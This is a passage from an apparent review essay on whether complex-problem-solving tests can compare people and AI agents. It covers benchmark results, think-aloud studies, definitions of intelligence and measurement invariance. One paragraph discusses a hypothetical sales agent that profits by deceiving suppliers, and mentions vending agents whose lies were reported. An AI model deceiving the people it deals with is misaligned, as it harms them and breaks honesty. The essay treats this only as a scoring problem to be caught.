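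| Model | Levels completed directly | Levels completed with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 183 (VISTA) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95 | 183 (VISTA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 137 | 183 (Provider Adapter) |

GPT-6 Astra finished 12 of the 25 games in the standard set-up and all 25 with an adapter that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. The Schema project reports a score of about 99% on the public games. The best agents therefore have little room left to improve on this part of the test. The gap between the columns is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues chose VISTA runs that had succeeded and had no control over how much computation each system used. The games are also public, so designers could have developed a harness on the same games they later used to test it.

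Even so, the same model can look weak or excellent depending on the software around it. This matters for the study of CPS because a harness like Schema records what each action changed and keeps a model of the system, which is part of what a MicroDYN participant has to do unaided.

### What people and agents do while they learn

A log of key presses records what a player did but not why. Someone who pushes the same block five times may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore asked paid volunteers to think aloud, as Dörner had asked his mayors to. Each volunteer had to finish a practice game and was then given up to three games, with an hour for each. After ten seconds of silence, an on-screen message reminded them to keep talking.

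The researchers analysed 144 completed games by 64 people, containing 136,876 actions, alongside 250 runs by agents. They catalogued 354 mechanisms and added code to the games that recorded when each one first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the transcripts and the agents' written reasoning to mark when a player first recognised each mechanism, classify the purpose of actions and identify errors. The researchers checked samples of its work and agreed with 97 of 100 judgements about recognition and all 30 about purpose. This agreement is good, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under study.

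The main comparison is between the 144 human games and 119 successful runs with VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Games with a rough, qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions: exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions: testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
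| Information-seeking actions: investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Information-seeking actions: several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People and agents both relied on what they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it failed. An agent compared a game to peg solitaire. People settled for a rough idea more often than agents did. In the game TU93, one person noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how long its delay was. An agent playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers, with a round trip of eight moves.

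People also seem more willing to try something just to see what happens. The size of this difference is uncertain, because more than a third of the agents' information-seeking actions fell into the mixed category. If many of those actions included exploring without a hypothesis, the difference would largely disappear.

Agents recognised a mechanism on average 24 actions after it first took effect, and people after 91. Agents were also more likely to recognise one before it had taken effect, in 7% to 11% of cases compared with 4% for people. These results may exaggerate any difference in learning speed, because people had instructions to put detailed commentary ahead of speed, and a person may understand a rule long before mentioning it. The researchers kept only completed games, so the data can't be used to estimate what share of people can finish them.

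Mistakes are also hard to compare, because agents write their beliefs down as explicit claims in notes and code, where errors are easy to spot. The coders found 593 false conclusions about mechanisms in the agents' 119 runs and only 15 in the 144 human games. Both groups later corrected about three-quarters of these errors. People made 136 slips in carrying out an action, such as clicking just outside a button, while the agents made seven.

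A model's written record may reveal little about what it can do. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra finished every game, but its public record showed that it had recognised only 41% of the mechanisms it could have encountered. In the standard set-up, it finished fewer than half the games, yet the figure was 78%. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such figures as a measure of competence.

Liu and colleagues call for new games partly because the current ones are too transparent. Most mechanisms have immediate, visible effects. The researchers suggest adding hidden states, chance events and delayed effects, which would make the games more like Tailorshop or the cold-storage depot.

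### Finding hidden causes by experiment

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* uses a much smaller system. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Under an OR rule, the machine lights up if any nexiom is on it. Under an AND rule, it lights up only if all of them are on it. The player tests combinations of objects on the machine, then names the nexioms and the rule. Any combination of the four objects could be the nexioms under either rule, which makes 16 × 2 = 32 possible explanations.

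The researchers measure what a test reveals in bits:

information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test / explanations left after it)

Suppose a player already knows that exactly two of the four objects are nexioms. That leaves six possible pairs and two possible rules, or 12 explanations. The player tests object 1 alone. If the machine lights up, only the three explanations with the OR rule and object 1 in the pair remain, so the test yields 2 bits. If it stays dark, nine remain, and the test yields about 0.4 bits. Under the AND rule, a single object never lights the machine, so testing three different objects one at a time rules out the OR rule but leaves all six pairs possible.

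VOTAT still works under the AND rule if the player starts with all four objects on the machine. The machine lights up, and removing a nexiom turns it off while removing any other object does not. Under the OR rule with two nexioms, removing any single object leaves the machine on. How well changing one thing at a time works therefore depends on the starting point, which participants in MicroDYN never have to consider because its equations are additive.

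The sample was 306 adults in three equal groups. One group chose its own tests, one watched another person's tests, and one proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests and saw the results found the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing their results. Planning tests evidently did not help people who could not see the results, and it may have made other people's results harder to follow. This supports the assumption behind microworlds that people learn something from acting on a system and seeing its response that they do not learn from watching.

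Six language models took the active version, with 24 trials for each rule. The table gives the share of people or trials with both the objects and the rule right:

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

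All six models did worse on the AND rule, as people did. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that models generally scored below the top human performers on the AND rule, but the researchers had picked those people for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them. The models' scores are also less reliable than 24 trials would suggest, because the trials were six arrangements repeated four times, with settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so little can be inferred from the weaker results about agents at the end of 2026.

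### Looking for evidence against a guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. A typical guess is "even numbers rising by two". Someone who then tests 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and takes it as confirmation. Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, because the rule was only that the numbers increase, and that yes refutes the guess. Favouring tests that fit one's guess is known as confirmation bias.

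*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted the task for eleven combinations of language model and reasoning mode. Each played 80 games, with 45 turns per game to find the rule. The study measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that fitted it. This ratio was 1.79 for Wason's participants who were right at their first announcement and 0.24 for those who were wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly sought confirmation. Their success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

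Models with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often, but factors other than bias also limited their success. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its success rose from 33% to 41% although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the guess can also be useful, because if the true rule is narrower than the guess, the test can fail and expose the error. Jhaveri and colleagues chose mostly broad rules, for which looking for counterexamples works well.

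They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to try a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. In the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The two-rule instruction lowered success in three of the other five. The gains resemble those Güss's team found when they asked participants in the firefighting task to reflect on their approach. They suggest that an agent's score depends partly on the instructions it gets about how to explore.

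### Knowing a system and using it

MicroDYN scores what people find out about a system separately from how well they steer it. Two recent tests do the same for agents. In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), an agent makes decisions in fields such as finance or health care without knowing the rule that determines the best action. Each case consists of several values, a few of which matter, and the agent picks one of four actions of increasing strength. The best action may depend on the sum of the relevant values, on whether all of them or any one of them passes a threshold, or on checking them in order of priority. Before deciding, the agent can invent cases and see how well each action would have worked.

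Partway through, the rule changes without warning. A new factor replaces an old one, and another starts to work in the opposite direction. Decisions are scored so that random choice gets 0 and perfect choice 100. The agent must also state which factors matter, once before the change and once at the end. The score for this answer, F1, penalises both omissions and false entries:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

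Suppose four factors matter and an agent names three, two of which are correct. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/4, and its F1 is about 0.57, or 57 on the scale below.

| Model | Decisions | Factors recognised | Changes recognised | Cases tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 78 | 64 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 74 | 48 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 78 | 45 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 66 | 26 | 42 |
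| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 57 | 10 | 23 |

DeepSeek's model identified the relevant factors as well as Gemini did, yet its decisions scored 14 points lower. An agent can identify the right factors and still decide badly if it has the direction or weight of one wrong, or misses a change. DeepSeek's model also tried the most cases, so too little testing hardly explains its lower score. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to try more cases, the average decision score fell by 2 points.

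By default, the program removes finished cases from the agent's view. Leaving them visible raised the average score by 9.4 points, and keeping the rule constant raised it by 6.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but are poor at choosing which evidence to collect. That is plausible, although they did not directly measure the quality of the cases the agents chose, and some of the 9.4 points may come from having more data.

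After the unannounced change, scores for the six models that had learned something dropped immediately by 27 points on average and never fully recovered. In over a third of the episodes that allowed the comparison, agents described the same rule before and after the change. They noticed a replaced factor more readily than a reversed one. This resembles the mayors and managers who went on as before while their results worsened, but no people took this test, so we don't know whether they would do better. An older study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested five models and 120 people on a card-sorting task in which they had to infer a matching rule that changed along the way. Most of the models did better than the people. That task has only a few possible rules, such as matching by colour or shape,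 so a player who notices the change can soon find the new rule.

Task2Quiz measures what an agent knows about its environment separately from whether it completes its tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 30 simulated buildings with rooms, containers, locked doors and keys, which the agent explores through text. The agent first carries out tasks that lead it through most of the building. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is locked. If the agent never had a chance to find something out, the correct answer is that it can't be known.

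| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks scored highest on the quiz. Funke, Buchner and Berry made a similar point about the sugar factory, that a good manager sees few unusual situations. To allow for this, the quiz treats "can't be known" as the right answer to questions about things an agent never encountered. But this may favour an unsuccessful agent. The less an agent has seen, the more questions have that answer, and they may be easier than questions that require remembering a detail, such as which way the kitchen lies from the cellar.

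This objection applies less to the differences between kinds of question. GPT-5.1 answered 63% of the questions about location correctly, but only 36% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. An agent sees where a box is as soon as it enters the room, but has to try the lid to learn whether the box is locked. An agent trying to finish a task in as few steps as possible has no reason to open a box it doesn't need.

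## Whether one definition and one test can serve people and machines

To decide whether an agent that outscores people on such tasks is also more intelligent, we first need to know what "intelligent" means. Rudolf Carnap used four criteria to decide when an exact scientific concept should replace an everyday one. Chen applies them to the proposal that intelligence is complex problem solving.

Similarity requires the new concept to fit most, but not necessarily all, of the cases in which people used the old one. "Fish" once included whales and seals, but zoologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful. Exactness requires clear rules for applying the concept. Fruitfulness requires the concept to help scientists state general laws, as temperature does. Chen also asks whether researchers can afford to test for the concept, and whether the results match performance outside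 the test. Simplicity matters least. Chen rejects any definition that fails badly on even one criterion.

| Criterion | In favour of the definition | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | AI researchers already judge systems by the hard problems they solve | Scores may reflect leaked answers, a narrow skill or a strong body |
| Exactness | | "Complex" has no agreed meaning and varies with the solver |
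| Fruitfulness | Useful in education and AI research | Hard problems may lack a known answer, and success may come by unethical means |
| Simplicity | Almost everyone understands it | |

The definition is simple only if "complex" is left undefined. Birney and Beckmann count 13 components in one published account of complex problem solving.

### When is a problem complex?

Chen considers the inexactness of "complex" the definition's worst flaw. The definition needs the word, because slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, and nobody would call them more intelligent than people even if they did it faster. But a task's complexity seems to vary with the solver, and Chen expects differences in hardware to make this worse for AI agents. Psychologists have had the same worry. Quesada and colleagues called complex problem solving "a field in search of a definition" in 2005, and Schoppek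 and colleagues asked thirteen years later whether the search was over.

The best reply is to describe the task separately from the solver. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, define complexity as the number of pieces of information someone has to process in parallel. A student at the cold-storage depot has to consider the current temperature, the wheel setting and the temperature some steps earlier, and so does an engineer who finds the task easy. What counts as a piece of information still depends on the task and its surroundings, so researchers have to fix both before comparing solvers.

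A count of this kind is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, point out that a computer can keep track of a great many items indefinitely. A system with 30 variables may therefore overwhelm a person but pose little difficulty for a program. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, instead judges difficulty by the strategies that succeed, so an environment is easy if many simple strategies do well in it. By this standard, the production line with two stocks is probably fairly easy, since a short rule based on Little's law controls it well. Yet people and ChatGPT agents both controlled it badly, so the standard doesn't predict who will struggle, even though it is the same for every solver.

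Pereyda and Holder tried a related measure, training neural networks of many sizes on five tasks and recording how the scores rose with size. The difficulty ranking matched expectations, with sorting pictures into 100 categories the hardest task and balancing a pole on a cart the easiest. But they had turned the pole task into labelling recorded situations, so none of the five tasks tested what happens when an action changes the next situation.

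Researchers can therefore define "complex" precisely by stating which measure they use. This answers Chen's objection to the word, but different measures may rank the same tasks in a different order of difficulty.

### A stronger body and a dishonest profit

Chen also imagines an ordinary person sitting in a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person can now solve more problems but is no more intelligent, so a definition based on solving problems would wrongly count them as more intelligent.

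Physical ability makes little difference in microworlds, because everyone acts through the same few sliders or typed commands. But an AI agent's performance can also depend on its harness, the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, the same model finished far more levels with a harness than without one. Researchers can test the model alone or with its harness, but they have to say which they tested. A person who gets no similar help is at a disadvantage against a model with a harness.

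Another of Chen's examples is an agent that achieves high sales by deception without being aware of the consequences. Should it count as highly intelligent? An agent that understands what it is doing can count as intelligent in the everyday sense, since people call some swindlers clever without approving of them. An agent that doesn't understand has overlooked a side effect, which is a typical failure in complex problem solving. The score will reflect this failure only if the simulation includes the consequences, such as suppliers who stop delivering once an agent has cheated them. Researchers can also make honesty one of the goals or report lies separately, as Andon Labs did for its vending machines. Chen's example is a good reason to distrust a bank balance as the only score, but a weak reason to reject the definition.

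### Problems without a known answer

If AI agents quickly solve every problem that people can solve, researchers will need harder problems to tell the agents apart. Chen fears that nobody will know the correct answers to these problems, so nobody will be able to score the agents' answers.

Testers who build a problem from its answer know the answer even if no person or model can work it out. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) chooses a rule, generates a sequence from it, and asks the model to continue the sequence. For example, the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" gives a sequence that begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro.

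The sequence also has to be long enough to exclude other rules that are about as simple. For example, a, b, b, c, c is too short. The next letter is c if each letter appears as many times as its position in the alphabet, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

The test measures difficulty in bits, using a small language model as the reference:

difficulty = bits needed to describe the rule, given the sequence + log₂(tokens needed to apply it)

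Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A description takes fewer bits if the reference model assigns it a higher probability. A probability of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits, and 1/1,024 to 10 bits. If a rule takes 40 bits to describe and the model needs 1,024 tokens to apply it, the difficulty is 40 + log₂(1,024) = 50 bits. Each additional bit doubles the estimated effort of searching for the rule.

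Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The items that the strongest model couldn't solve covered a range of about 190 bits, so the test could also measure much stronger models. But a sequence doesn't change in response to what the solver does, so these results show only that researchers can score unsolved puzzles.

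The same approach works for systems that change. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) draw a mathematical problem at random, such as how much stock to order over several periods, and calculate the best result. A language model then turns the problem into a scenario in which an agent acts step by step, so the best result is known before anyone starts. Chen's objection still applies to problems that nobody can build from a solution, such as how to settle a conflict between two countries.

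### A formula that rewards breadth

Chen leaves open whether an agent that excels at one problem is more intelligent than one that does fairly well at many. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Most people would call the broader agent more intelligent, but anyone who wants a single score has to decide which problems to include and how much each counts.

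Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give an exact answer. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent: any rule that sets the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far |
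| *μ* | An environment: a rule that sets the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, from 0 to 1 |
| *K*(*μ*) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer |
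| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every additional bit |
| Σ | The sign for adding up all the weighted rewards |
| Υ(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An invented example with only four environments shows how the weights work. A specialist gets the full reward in a complicated game and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets half the reward in three simple environments and nothing in the game:

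| Environment | *K* in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Game | 20 | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.00000095 | 0.109 |

The generalist scores much higher than the specialist. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low because it only plays chess, even below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

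The formula's setup closely resembles complex problem solving. The agent starts without knowing the environment, its actions affect what happens next, and some rewards come late. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will keep resting, like a manager who avoids every investment that lowers this month's cash.

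The formula is more exact and broader than "solving complex problems", and it doesn't depend on norms from human test-takers. But it leaves out some of what Dörner considered essential. Each environment combines everything that matters into a single reward, so the agent never has to decide what to aim for or how to weigh conflicting goals.

The weights are also nearly the opposite of what a researcher studying complex problem solving would choose. A simulated town whose shortest program is 1,000 bits longer than a puzzle's has a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, but success in that particular town would have no noticeable effect on the score.

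Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An IQ test might ask how 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Since intelligent people choose 10, Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards preferring the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

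The weights are hard to defend for the problems that interested Dörner. Preferring a simple rule is sensible for number series, but a mayor who expects a town to follow one will overlook side effects. The alternative is to weight environments by how often they occur in real life. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) consider a reference computer that closely resembles the real world, which would have this effect. They chose a very simple one because a realistic one is far harder to develop.

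### Why nobody can calculate it directly

No computer program can compute *K* for every environment. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a search would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is just slow. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

Scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. If one computer has a built-in command for handling lists, environments based on lists have shorter programs on it and count for more. On another, environments based on logical rules may have shorter programs. Changing the computer alters every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect only minor effects for very capable agents, as long as the reference computer is simple.

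Legg and Veness avoid calculating *K* by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol, in a language with very few commands. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so a plain average over the environments they define gives simple environments more weight. Legg and Veness discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps between two of the agent's actions. They also pair each program with a copy whose rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

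Legg and Veness tested only artificial agents. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) used a test based on similar ideas to compare people with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The people did no better, though the researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They suspected that random, abstract environments don't suit people, and concluded that a test may work well for people and for machines separately but still not measure both on one scale.

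### The same score in a person and an agent

Among people, CPS and IQ correlate at 0.43 on average. This correlation describes only how people differ from one another, so it doesn't show that a machine with a high CPS score also has a high level of whatever IQ tests measure. For example, people who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to do well on other mental tests. A pocket calculator is quicker than anyone, but its speed isn't linked to any other ability, so nobody takes it as a sign of general intelligence.

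Legg and Hutter make a similar point about IQ tests. Psychologists can assume that a person is more than a collection of methods, each for one type of IQ question, but a computer program might be exactly that.

Birney and Beckmann criticise the assumption that correlations found by comparing people also hold within each person. They also argue that complex problem solving may be more like a composite of several skills than a single ability that produces them. If so, a person and an agent could get the same total score from different skills. The total can still be useful for prediction, but it doesn't show which skills produced it.

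Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. To compare two groups, a test needs measurement invariance, which means that members of both groups with the same level of an ability have the same chances of each score. A common way to check this uses a simple model:

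score = *α* + *λ* × ability + error

The number *α* is the expected score at an ability of zero, and *λ* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose that both numbers differ between people and agents, perhaps because agents can calculate exactly whatever their ability to explore. Ignoring error, the same score then stands for different levels of ability:

| Group | *α* | *λ* | Ability at a score of 68 | Ability at a score of 76 |
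|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Agents | 60 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The person has more of the ability than the agent at 68 and less at 76. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why equal scores need not mean equal ability.

Researchers check invariance in three steps (*Plausible but Not Valid*, 2026). They test whether the same underlying abilities account for the scores in both groups, then whether each task's loading, *λ*, is the same in both groups, and then whether its intercept, *α*, is. If *λ* differs, scores on the task depend more strongly on the underlying abilities in one group than in the other. If only *α* differs, the scores still can't be compared directly.

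A questionnaire that works for people can fail badly when given to language models. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models and compared the answers with those of people. Many questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so their average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Models that agreed with one kind also tended to agree with the other, so their answers mostly reflected a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

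These results show that a test can work well among people but measure something else in models. However, they come from questionnaires rather than performance tests, and an agent can't bring a simulated factory to its targets just by agreeing with everything. The results therefore don't show whether CPS tests have the same problem.

Lifelike microworlds in particular may also not measure the same thing in people and machines. Dörner and Funke want tests of complex problem solving to provoke the emergency reaction reliably, so a person's score would depend partly on staying calm. An agent's score can't reflect this if the agent has nothing comparable to lose control of.

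Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. Such tests could measure AI better, but they would not provide the comparison between AI and people that many want. Chen sees the same problem with a separate IQ test for AI, since a score of 130 would mean different things for a person and a machine.

Researchers can still compare how well people and agents perform a specified task under specified conditions, even if the two don't share an ability. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative. Claiming that people and agents share an ability, or that one has more of it, requires separate evidence.

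### Memory, time and a regression

Even a comparison of performance is misleading if one side already has the answers. Chen warns that the test problems may be in AI systems' training data, which is why Allen and McDonald disguised Back Bay Battery. Drawing a new test system at random for each run makes memorised numbers useless. It doesn't remove prior knowledge of how to explore, but people have some of that too, because they learn at school to vary one thing at a time.

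Practice is harder to rule out. Shen and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on generated systems, from a stock of 3,300, and then gave it new ones. They presented each problem in three ways, with 0 for a simple default strategy and 1 for the best possible result:

| How the model met the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, with the option to run code | 0.962 | 0.992 |
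| Step by step, with all the values given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step by step, with the values hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, the model could solve written versions of the problems almost perfectly but failed when it had to act. Hiding the values made little further difference. In one problem with seven periods and a shared budget of 29 units, it planned each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three and scored zero. Solving a written problem is therefore a poor substitute for running a system, which supports Dörner's distinction between the two.

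The gains from training extended to eight kinds of problem that the model had not practised. In a simulated online business, its average final balance more than tripled. The model had learned something more general than the answers to particular items. But this also means a company can prepare an agent by training it on thousands of systems, while most human participants have never seen one. A large difference in their scores could then be mostly due to practice.

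Time is hard to compare between people and machines. A participant in MicroDYN has a few minutes, while an agent may write thousands of words before each move or finish in seconds. Legg and Hutter leave computing effort out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But they do count how quickly an agent learns from experience, since a slow learner misses out on rewards. Giving everyone the same number of actions follows this reasoning and is easier than equating a minute of human thought with a minute of computing. Researchers should still report time and cost, because an agent that thinks for an hour before each move would be of little use in fighting a fire.

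Code can change what a task requires. Most MicroDYN items have three inputs and three outputs, according to Schoppek and Fischer, so six well-chosen rounds are enough to find all 18 weights. An agent that can run code needs only to recognise that the system is linear, choose the rounds and call a standard regression routine, which finds the weights that best fit the data. It can then use code to calculate the inputs that reach the target.

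People solving a MicroDYN item have to compare the rounds, remember what they found and allow for the system's own dynamics without tools such as regression. These demands probably explain much of the correlation between MicroDYN scores and reasoning in people. An agent that runs a regression has solved the item legitimately, and recognizing that a regression will work takes some understanding. But its perfect score is not evidence that it did the reasoning people need.

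### An illustrative test

The following design shows how researchers could deal with these problems. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

A program draws 100 systems at random. Each has four inputs and six outputs, and some outputs change without any action. At least one effect is delayed, and at least one depends on the value of another variable, so a simple linear regression would give the wrong answer. Two goals conflict, and participants know in advance how much each one counts. Each participant, human or AI, has 15 actions to explore the system and 12 to steer it. Leaving all inputs at zero for a round also uses an action.

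Every system comes with either a neutral cover story, which uses labels such as "input 2", or a misleading one, which might call an input "fertiliser" although it reduces the harvest. Beckmann and colleagues call the influence of such wording on people the "semantic effect" and describe it as well documented. A participant who does much worse with the misleading story is relying on expectations without checking them enough. The researchers would first have to confirm that people and agents expect fertiliser to do the same thing.

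Participants also work either with or without code. In the runs with code, people get a tool that fits equations to their results when they press a button, because many of them can't program.

The score for each run places the result between random play and the best possible result:

score = (result − random play) / (optimum − random play)

Suppose random play earns 20 points on a system and the optimum is 100. A person who earns 52 points scores 32/80 = 0.40, and an agent that earns 76 scores 56/80 = 0.70. A result below 20 gives a negative score, which researchers should keep because it shows the participant did worse than random play. Shen and colleagues use a similar scale but set negative scores to zero.

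On this system, the agent achieved 70% of the possible improvement over random play, and the person 40%. The agent did better, but it isn't 1.75 times as intelligent, or even 1.75 times as good at steering, because the ratio depends on which baseline counts as zero. If doing nothing earns 44 points and the researchers use that as the baseline, the agent's score becomes 57% and the person's 14%, a ratio of four. Changing the baseline can also change who has the higher average across several systems, though not who did better on any one of them.

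A score of 0.70 may also understate how well a player did, because the optimum assumes that the player knows the system from the start. A player who has to explore first cannot count on reaching it. If the best strategy for such a player earns 84 points on average, the highest average score they can expect is 0.80.

A single run each would show very little, because either participant may have been lucky. Suppose the researchers test 100 people and 100 runs of the agent in each condition, and find these averages:

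| Cover story | Code | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | no | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | yes | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Misleading | no | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Misleading | yes | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The original gap of 0.30 is between people without code and an agent with it. When neither has code, the gap is 0.05. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.035, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The agent's clear advantage comes from how it uses code, and people gain much less from being given the fitting tool.

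Which comparison matters depends on the question. A company that wants someone to run its warehouse will let the agent use code, so 0.70 is the relevant figure. A psychologist who wants to know whether the agent reasons better than people should look at the runs without code, although the agent can still do a good deal of arithmetic in its written reasoning. When the stories are misleading, the agent without code relies on the labels more than people do and performs worse than they do, which the neutral runs don't show.

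The averages also apply only to this agent and these people. Researchers can learn how reliable one model is by running it a hundred times, but they can't learn about AI agents in general that way. If the agent's developer had trained it on similar systems, the researchers would need to give people comparable practice before attributing the gap to anything else.

To claim that people and agents use the same ability, researchers would have to test many different agents and give both groups a broad set of other tests. They could then check whether *α* and *λ* agree. A useful first step would be to see which systems each group finds hard. If delays lower people's scores most, while agents struggle mainly when goals conflict, comparing the groups' average scores would miss the most interesting difference between them. If both groups find the same systems hard, a shared ability becomes more plausible,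 but two different methods can fail on the same system.

Like MicroDYN, the design does not test the choice of goals, so an agent could score 0.70 and still be unable to choose suitable goals as mayor of Lohhausen.
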